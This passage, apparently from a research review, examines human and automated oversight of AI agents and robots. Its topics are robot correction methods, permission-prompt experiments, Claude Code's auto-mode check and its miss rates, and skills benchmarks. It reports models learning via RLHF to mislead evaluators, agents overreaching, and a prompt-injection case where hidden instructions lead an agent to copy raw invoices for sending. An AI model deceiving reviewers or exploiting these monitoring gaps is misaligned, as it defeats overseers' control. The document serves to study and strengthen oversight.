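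However, the formula leaves out the time a person spends watching. Under HG-DAgger, the supervisor has to watch the whole attempt, about 117 steps on average, to know when to intervene, while ThriftyDAgger lets them do something else until the robot requests help.

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people, who each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best, the averages were 5.1 and 20.9. When the participants had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks, but the participants had no time for the card game. Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger.

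Even so, participants using ThriftyDAgger spent about 179 of the 350 steps operating a robot. Three robots took up half of one person's time, so at that rate a supervisor could manage about six, and only if no two needed help at the same moment. The study was also small, and its sessions were too short to show whether participants would tire over a day.

### Combining corrections with trial and error

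All the DAgger methods train the robot to copy the person, including their hesitations and mistakes. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which the robot instead learns from whether the task succeeded, and the corrections lead it to situations where success is possible. The robot can then drop any part of a correction that doesn't help.

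The person first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure, which are used to train a classifier to recognise a finished task. They then demonstrate the task 20 to 30 times. Finally, they supervise the training and use a hand controller to take over when the robot gets stuck. For comparison, the researchers trained a second robot with HG-DAgger on the same number of attempts and roughly as many corrections. Some of the results, each from 100 test attempts, are below.

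| Task | Hours of training | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on all twelve separately trained tasks, with just under 24 hours of training in total. A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. On the ten tasks where the comparison actually used HG-DAgger, which trains a robot to copy a human teacher, that robot's success rate averaged 54%. It was also slower, because its training did not reward it for working faster than the teacher.

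The corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. When robots trained on three tasks with 200 demonstrations but no corrections, their success rate dropped to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for the dashboard panel. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that is hard to correct halfway through. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robots failed at all three tasks.

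The share of steps on which the person intervened fell to zero during HIL-SERL's training, whereas with HG-DAgger it did not steadily decline. The drop to zero is good evidence that the robot was learning, but it understates the human effort, since somebody still had to watch during the long stretches without a correction. The researchers also found that short, specific corrections worked best. If the person often took over for a long time and finished the task, the training algorithm overestimated how well the robot was doing, and learning became unstable.

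### Robots that learn on the job

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applied similar ideas to tasks that take minutes rather than the seconds needed in HIL-SERL. Its robot makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. It runs on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes. A second model learns from these records to predict how far the robot is from finishing. Training then favours actions that made more progress than expected.

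On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and Physical Intelligence's public announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), reports a success rate of over 90% on the stages of that task. These gains don't measure the value of corrections alone, because the robot also learned from its own attempts.

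Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that experts correct unevenly, and that a correction rarely teaches the robot to be faster. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leave the fine detail to practice. But their training marks every corrective action as good, which they say is reasonable if experts always correct well. If an expert in a hurry grabbed a cup clumsily, the robot would learn the clumsy grip.

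*BEE* (2026) addresses this weakness, starting from the observation that people's corrections are consistent in some respects but not others. A person guiding a plug into a socket, for instance, might always choose the same height but vary the angle. A model learns to predict both the correction and how consistent it would be. The robot must then stay close to the human action where people are consistent, but may depart from it elsewhere.

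*BEE* averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for RLT, another method for improving a vision-language-action model through practice. It also needed the fewest interventions on all three real-world tasks. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

RLT, also from Physical Intelligence, leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small one to adjust the robot's movements in the hardest part of a task (*Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL*, 2026). Training the robot to plug in an Ethernet cable took two hours, of which 15 minutes were robot data and the rest was resets and other overhead. Afterwards the robot typically needed 66 steps, compared with 228 before training and 146 when a person operated it by remote control.

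Corrections are optional in RLT, and neither of Physical Intelligence's two posts reports how many people made. *Physical AI* recommends that every robot evaluation report the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents alongside success. Without the intervention rate, a factory owner can't tell whether "two hours of training" means two hours of an expert's work or a few brief checks.

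Another approach learns from the fact that a person stepped in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the person's corrective action doesn't have to be good. This teaches the robot to avoid takeovers. Safe interruptibility is meant to prevent that kind of learning, though it does little harm if the robot can only avoid takeovers by doing the job better.

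In *UniIntervene++*, a separate intervention agent, rather than a person, decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A person remains as a backstop. The intervention agent resembles the Blocker, but it keeps learning alongside the robot. That might help with failures like the one in *Road Runner*, where the agent's behaviour changed and the Blocker stayed the same. Somebody still has to notice when both the robot and the intervention agent are wrong.

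Most of these robots don't have to change while they work. *Physical AI* points out that developers who collect experience in batches can test each new version on the robot before continuing, so they could add a change gate at that point. As a further precaution, Amin and colleagues start each round of training from the original model rather than the latest version, because this helps prevent the robot's behaviour from drifting over several rounds.

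### Corrections in words

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) has people correct a robot in language instead of with a hand controller, which can show the robot what to do but not why. In its system, ARCHITECT, coding agents write the program that controls a robot arm. A supervisor watches and says what should change, and the agents use a record of the program's run to work out which part of the code the comment refers to. They then save the corrected behaviour as a skill. The system outperformed vision-language-action models on long tasks such as folding cloth, and it needed less help on new tasks as its library of skills grew. Each skill is readable code, so a person can inspect what the agents have learned before it goes live, which isn't possible with a change to a model's weights.

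Databricks, a data software company, uses written feedback to improve agents that answer questions for businesses. Its method, agent learning from human feedback, turns sentences such as "ignore all data before May 1990" into technical changes to the agent. Databricks' *Introducing Agent Bricks* explains that most feedback is a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a thumbs down doesn't show which of an agent's many parts is at fault. If any one of 64 settings could be responsible, finding it takes at least six yes-or-no answers, while a written sentence may identify the problem at once.

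Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* presents a way for agents to learn from very little human feedback, and claims it drastically improves answers on the DocsQA test. Databricks is describing its own product, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

People tend to write corrections as general rules, which the agent can then apply too broadly, a risk that hand corrections mostly lack. The expert who wrote "ignore all data before May 1990" may have been thinking of one report with unreliable early figures. If the agent applies the sentence everywhere, it will fail on questions about 1989. A change gate could catch this by testing the new rule on questions the expert wasn't looking at.

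People also correct agents without meaning to teach them. An airline employee who edits a drafted reply before sending it leaves a record of what they preferred without spending extra time. But the reason for the edit is hard to work out. The employee might have deleted a paragraph because it was false, or because this customer was in a hurry. Written reasons like those AskALCF's experts give would avoid some of this guesswork, but they take time to write.

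### Skills written by people and by agents

An expert can write down a procedure in advance instead of correcting an agent after each mistake. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much this helps by having agents attempt each task with and without skills that people have curated. A program checks the results. In the latest edition, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, curated skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points across combinations. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation.

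Agents did not get the same benefit from skills they wrote themselves. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports that in an earlier edition of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered success by 1.3 points on average compared with no skills. That edition covered 86 tasks and seven combinations, with 7,308 recorded runs. The review offers the hypothesis that models can't yet reliably write the procedures they would benefit from reading, and calls for replication on other benchmarks.

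The two figures come from different editions, and the tasks changed between them, so the 17.9-point gap can't be taken as the value of human authorship. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which tests a method for agents that improve their own skills, compared the current set of 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found only 79 in common. Some of those 79 also had new instructions, skills or environments. The two results still point the same way, but the size of the difference is unknown.

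*SoK* reports that skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points, despite the average gain. The worst cases were tasks that the model already did well, where the skill gave conflicting guidance. An airline that adds a written procedure for simple seat changes might therefore make its agent worse at them. Someone approving a new skill needs to see results for the individual tasks it will affect, including the ones the agent already handles, rather than only an average.

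The agent also has to load a good skill at the right moment. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) ran 84 *SkillsBench* tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The researchers first told the agent to load all the curated skills, then let it decide which to load, and then mixed in irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially over these steps, although the right skills were available every time. As a learning agent's library grows, each new skill may pass its own test and still make the others harder to find. A change gate that tests one skill at a time won't detect this.

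### When approval stops tracking the truth

In most of the robot experiments, somebody could see whether the plug was in the socket. Long answers and code are harder to judge, so an agent trained on people's judgements can learn to persuade them instead of doing the work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this in question answering and programming, with real people as judges. It found that a model trained on an imperfect reward learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when it was wrong. Lang and colleagues describe the same danger in theory.

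A control experiment helps to show that the reward caused the problem. The researchers retrained the model with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose and misleading side effects became less common, but people's approval rose only slightly and in some cases fell. On the question-answering task, the reward gave the model no incentive to explain itself well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

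That second result is a reason for caution at change gates as well as in training. The next table illustrates the same pattern with invented figures, in which evaluators judge 100 answers from each version of an agent.

| Version | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Trained on approval | 60 | 54 | 22 | 76 |
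| Trained on correctness | 70 | 52 | 6 | 58 |

An approver who judges versions by the total number of answers evaluators accept will release the second version, even though it is no more accurate than the original and evaluators accept 22 of its 40 wrong answers. They will reject the third version, although it is the most accurate and the least misleading.

Developers can avoid this mistake where they have an independent check, such as a set of programming tests. They can also ask for better explanations separately, once the answers are reliably correct. Many of an airline's decisions have no such check when they are made. If the agent wrongly tells a passenger that her ticket is not refundable, and she believes it and leaves satisfied, the airline will count the conversation as a success unless somebody later compares the reply with the fare rules.

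## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

A permission prompt is useful only if the person who reads it refuses the dangerous requests. Researchers can measure how often people refuse by planting a dangerous request among ordinary ones and recording the answer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, did coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had been changed.

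Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which now replaces most prompts in Claude Code by default, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
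| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking these testers to review whatever the check let through would have helped very little, because they caught only 6 of those 116 commands (5%). They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so the testers and the check probably tended to miss the same commands.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster than the others from the start.

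Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% even early on. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything until the prompts exceed a fixed capacity, so the simulation probably overstates how much an airline would gain just by sending its staff fewer prompts.

### How far the result reaches

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to justify replacing prompts with its own automated check. Sampling error is not a serious worry, because with this many testers the true catch rate for similar people and commands probably lies between 12% and 16%. The choice of commands matters more. Anthropic built the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to fit that description. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the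 experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

The testers were not working on their own projects. Someone whose own files are at stake has more reason to read the prompt and can better tell which commands are out of place. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The experiment also tested only one kind of error. People might do relatively better on mistakes that only they can recognise. For example, an airline employee who has just spoken to a customer knows that she asked for a price, not a cancellation, but an automated check that receives only the cancellation command cannot detect the mistake.

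The testers also weren't specialists with time set aside to guard a system they were responsible for. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Nobody in the study approved a change to an agent. An approver at a change gate might see a few proposals a week, each with test results, instead of dozens of commands in a session. The other experiments on agents in this section didn't test approval of changes either, so they are only indirect evidence about change gates.

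### Why people miss rare dangers

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. This is an assumption, not a measured rate. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous prompts, they have to read on average

1,000 / 0.136 ≈ 7,350

prompts for each danger they stop, and about six other dangerous actions get through in the meantime. If they catch only 5%, as the testers did late in a session, they have to read 20,000 prompts, and 19 dangerous actions get through.

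The rarity of dangerous commands causes trouble for automated checks too. If a check blocks 89% of dangerous commands but also 1% of harmless ones (again an assumed figure), it will block about 11 harmless commands for every dangerous one. Users who see mostly false alarms may stop taking its warnings seriously.

The calculation for people may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that they stay equally alert however rare the danger is. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). People looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who seldom find anything become more inclined to answer "no".

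People also miss more signals after they have been watching for a while, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In 1948, Norman Mackworth, a psychologist studying why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours. The pointer normally moved one step a second, and they had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

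Automation bias is a separate problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch. Some also had an automated aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action that the gauges plainly contradicted, about 65% followed the recommendation.

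All three effects probably work against a person approving an agent's actions. Dangerous requests are rare, the prompts keep coming, and each one is a recommendation from a system that is usually right. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the three effects, though the low catch rate early in a session suggests that tiredness was not the main cause of the misses.

### Deciding in advance

If people judge badly when prompts interrupt them, letting them set rules beforehand might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying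 a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight necessary actions go ahead and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the participant. People in a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. A few of the assistant's actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

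| | Decided every action | Model filtered actions first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the filtered group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

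The rules offered little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so they still had to decide at run time. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at run time, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Participants often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They had to decide on such an action in 56 cases and approved it in 24 of them.

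People with rules also approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they saw, 67% compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect their reasons. The comparison includes only actions for which people had chosen "ask".

Yan added 19 people to the rules group later, without random assignment. The result doesn't depend on them, since the gap between the rules group and the group that decided everything was 25 points in the original random sample. The rules did not reliably save time or match people's earlier preferences better, although Yan had predicted both. Overreach is also not always harmful. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested phone call to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of it. So these blocking rates are not comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

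The group with the filter was a small test of whether seeing fewer harmless prompts leaves people more attention for the others. The model removed eight of the eleven necessary actions from this group's queue, but the group blocked no more overreach than people who saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

People in the rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt. At that pace, reading the 7,350 prompts in the earlier calculation would take more than 18 hours for each danger stopped.

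### Watching an agent use a screen

Some agents operate ordinary websites by clicking and typing, so supervisors have many small actions to follow. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants watched attentively, but many missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites with dark patterns, design tricks that push users into choices they don't want. One site had a pre-ticked box for consent to share the user's data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight recorded runs by Operator, OpenAI's screen agent. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

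Averaged over the 16 tricks, people avoided a trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. The researchers write that supervision helped on 14 of the 16, but their table shows an improvement on 10, no difference on 4 and a decline on 2. Much of the gain may come from the agent. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask on the other five. The person's judgement should matter most on those five, but supervisors avoided them only 54% of the time, though this was still better than the 33% for people working alone.

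Supervisors often avoided a dark pattern without noticing it, by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent chose and ignored the rest of the page, so they couldn't tell whether it had chosen well. The researchers call this narrow focus attentional tunnelling.

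More time and better information may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge eight jobs each that an agent had finished, half of them incorrectly. They had about five minutes per job and could look things up online. For four of the jobs, they used the agent's usual log of steps and screenshots. For the other four, the researchers added a list of the job's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

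| | Usual log | Log with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per job, in seconds | 233 | 221 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 errors with each display, so the gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer good results. When participants spotted an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their judgement with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because the list showed a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it was met.

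With only 12 people, these numbers are rough, but they are still a warning for change gates because the reviewers spent almost four minutes on each job and missed nearly half the errors. A company could easily mistake their greater confidence for better oversight. Reviewers may not notice the problem themselves. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe times when they had checked an AI's work less carefully, but often had not realised it at the time.

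### Approving a plan

An agent can also present its whole plan for approval before it starts. This gives people fewer decisions to make and lets them see how the steps fit together.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Half the participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, while the others had to use it unchanged. Separately, half could correct individual actions as the agent carried out the plan. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5.

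Editing did more harm than good to the plans. Three plans started with a perfect score of 5.0, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. On one of these three tasks, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when participants edited the plan and then left the agent to carry it out. Editing clearly improved only one flawed plan, which combined two payments in a single step, so that the agent made only one of them. Most participants did not find this fault, and the plan's score rose from 2.0 to about 2.3, while the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%.

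On a different task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the agent's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. A person who approved only the plan could not have prevented this mistake, because it was not in the plan.

Neither kind of involvement made people better at telling when to trust the agent. Many trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. These participants were editing as well as approving, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done if they could only approve or reject a plan. But an approver who edits a proposed change should have the edited version tested again, since the edit itself might do harm.

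People can also check an agent's work partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at intermediate points with a single check at the end. If an agent takes 30 steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at step 4, someone who checks only at the end discovers it after another 26 steps, or almost nine minutes of wasted work. Checking after step 10 reduces the waste to two minutes. Each check also takes time, so Zhou and colleagues built a model to choose the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

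In one experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Intermediate checks reduced the total time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This is good evidence that well-placed checks save work, but not that they stop dangerous actions, because the model is designed to save time and assumes that the agent can always redo a failed step.

### Showing effects instead of commands

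A prompt may show the exact command without making clear what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 incident reports the paper examined.

Earlier steps may also make an action dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

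Their remedy is a prompt that repeats the user's original restriction, shows the reviewer the exact action and describes its effect in one sentence, for example that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows. A monitoring program determines the effect by tracking where each file came from. The prompt doesn't state whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious.

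| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| The restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Compared with a short description, the last prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half but took twice as long. Most of that improvement came from giving people more information, and the value of arranging it around the effect is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last prompt than with the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The effect statement brought no improvement when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier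 steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two prompts.

In ordinary work, the cost depends heavily on how common dangerous requests are. The following figures compare the last prompt with the short description, assuming the rates and times from the experiment stay the same.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Extra reading time per additional danger stopped | Extra harmless requests refused per additional danger stopped |
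|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 minutes | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 hours | 189 |

So a detailed prompt makes sense for a small number of requests that another check has already flagged as risky. An airline might use one for refunds above a certain amount, but not for every seat change. People would probably also miss a larger share of dangerous requests if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, as they did with the rare tools in Wolfe and colleagues' pictures.

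The monitoring program might prevent much of the harm without a human reviewer. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues let it block suspicious actions. With blocking, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. The program still missed some violations, and in those cases a prompt based on its account would have falsely reassured the reviewer. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice when a prompt misstates an action's effect.

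### Judging first, and planting tests

Another remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

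An airline, for example, could ask the employee "What did the customer request?" before showing that the agent wants to cancel the customer's ticket. If each answer takes ten seconds, 300 prompts would add 50 minutes of work a day. None of the agent experiments above tested this on permission prompts, and after a few hundred questions people may answer as automatically as they now click "approve".

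A company can also plant known dangerous requests to keep reviewers alert. Airports do this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback kept people readier to report a target during the long stretches that followed, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Several other attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed. The practice sessions also led to more false alarms, because they made people more willing to say "yes" but no better at telling targets from other objects.

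Anthropic's experiment used a planted request only to measure people, and nobody has shown that planting requests improves people's decisions about agents' actions. But the measurement is useful on its own and takes little time. If an airline's staff answer 2,000 prompts a day and 20 more are planted, reading the extra prompts takes about three minutes a day in total, at nine seconds each. After five working days, the airline has 100 results. If staff caught 14 of the planted requests, their true catch rate on requests like these is probably between 8% and 22%, which is precise enough to show that the prompts are not working. The planted requests have to look like real ones, and approving one must never carry out the action.

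## Data from agents in use: approvals, interruptions and review queues

Planting a dangerous command in a test shows how often people catch it there, which may differ from how often they would in their own projects. Records of ordinary use cover those projects, but they rarely show which approved requests were dangerous. Most published records concern coding agents, and the most detailed come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it measures.

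### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Many people also avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules letting the agent run some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, and some of these rules allow more than they seem to. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Each rule changes the agent's permissions, usually without review by anyone but the user.

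Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. If 10 in 1,000 requests are dangerous and two reviewers each refuse 30, both have a 97% approval rate, even if one refuses all 10 dangerous requests and the other refuses none of them.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who refuses at random |
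|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 on average |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 29.7 of 990 on average |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. The experiment in which testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands is therefore much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure.

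The 39% shows that users don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they notice dangers in plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Permission prompts usually concern how to do the work, which users had mostly left to the agent.

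### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's alternative to prompts is auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the procedure:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do actions covered by the user's narrower rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any program run.
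2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which records changes to code.
3. For everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, a language model gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block the action if in doubt.
4. If it blocks the action, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step. The action goes ahead if the model now finds it acceptable.

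The model works from more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying data, sending it outside the company and switching off logging. It also has to judge whether the user authorized the action, and an action isn't authorized just because it would help with the user's goal. For example, the model should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the model towards approval, and stops instructions hidden in a web page from reaching it. But the model sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the model's input doesn't show whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

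When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and normally looks for a safer way to continue without involving the user, though it can also ask the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. If it is running without anyone to ask, it stops.

This rule calls the person when the check repeatedly blocks the agent, regardless of how sure the check is. If the check wrongly allows a dangerous action, there is no block, so the mistake doesn't count towards calling the person. Under the theory of learning to defer, a system should ask the person in cases where the person is likely to judge better, and a count of blocks doesn't measure that.

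Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organizations. Anthropic's safety figures come only from Claude Code, so they may not hold for people using the other apps for email or documents.

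### How often the check is wrong

The March post gives error rates for the quick answer alone and for the full procedure.

| Test | Error | Quick answer alone | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

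The second look removes most false rejects but adds false accepts. The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the check might do better or worse on them.

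In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The airline agent makes a similar mistake when it takes a question about the cancellation fee as a request to cancel. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

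Anthropic has since strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that invented attacks to test it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of them, but the improved check also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never saw.

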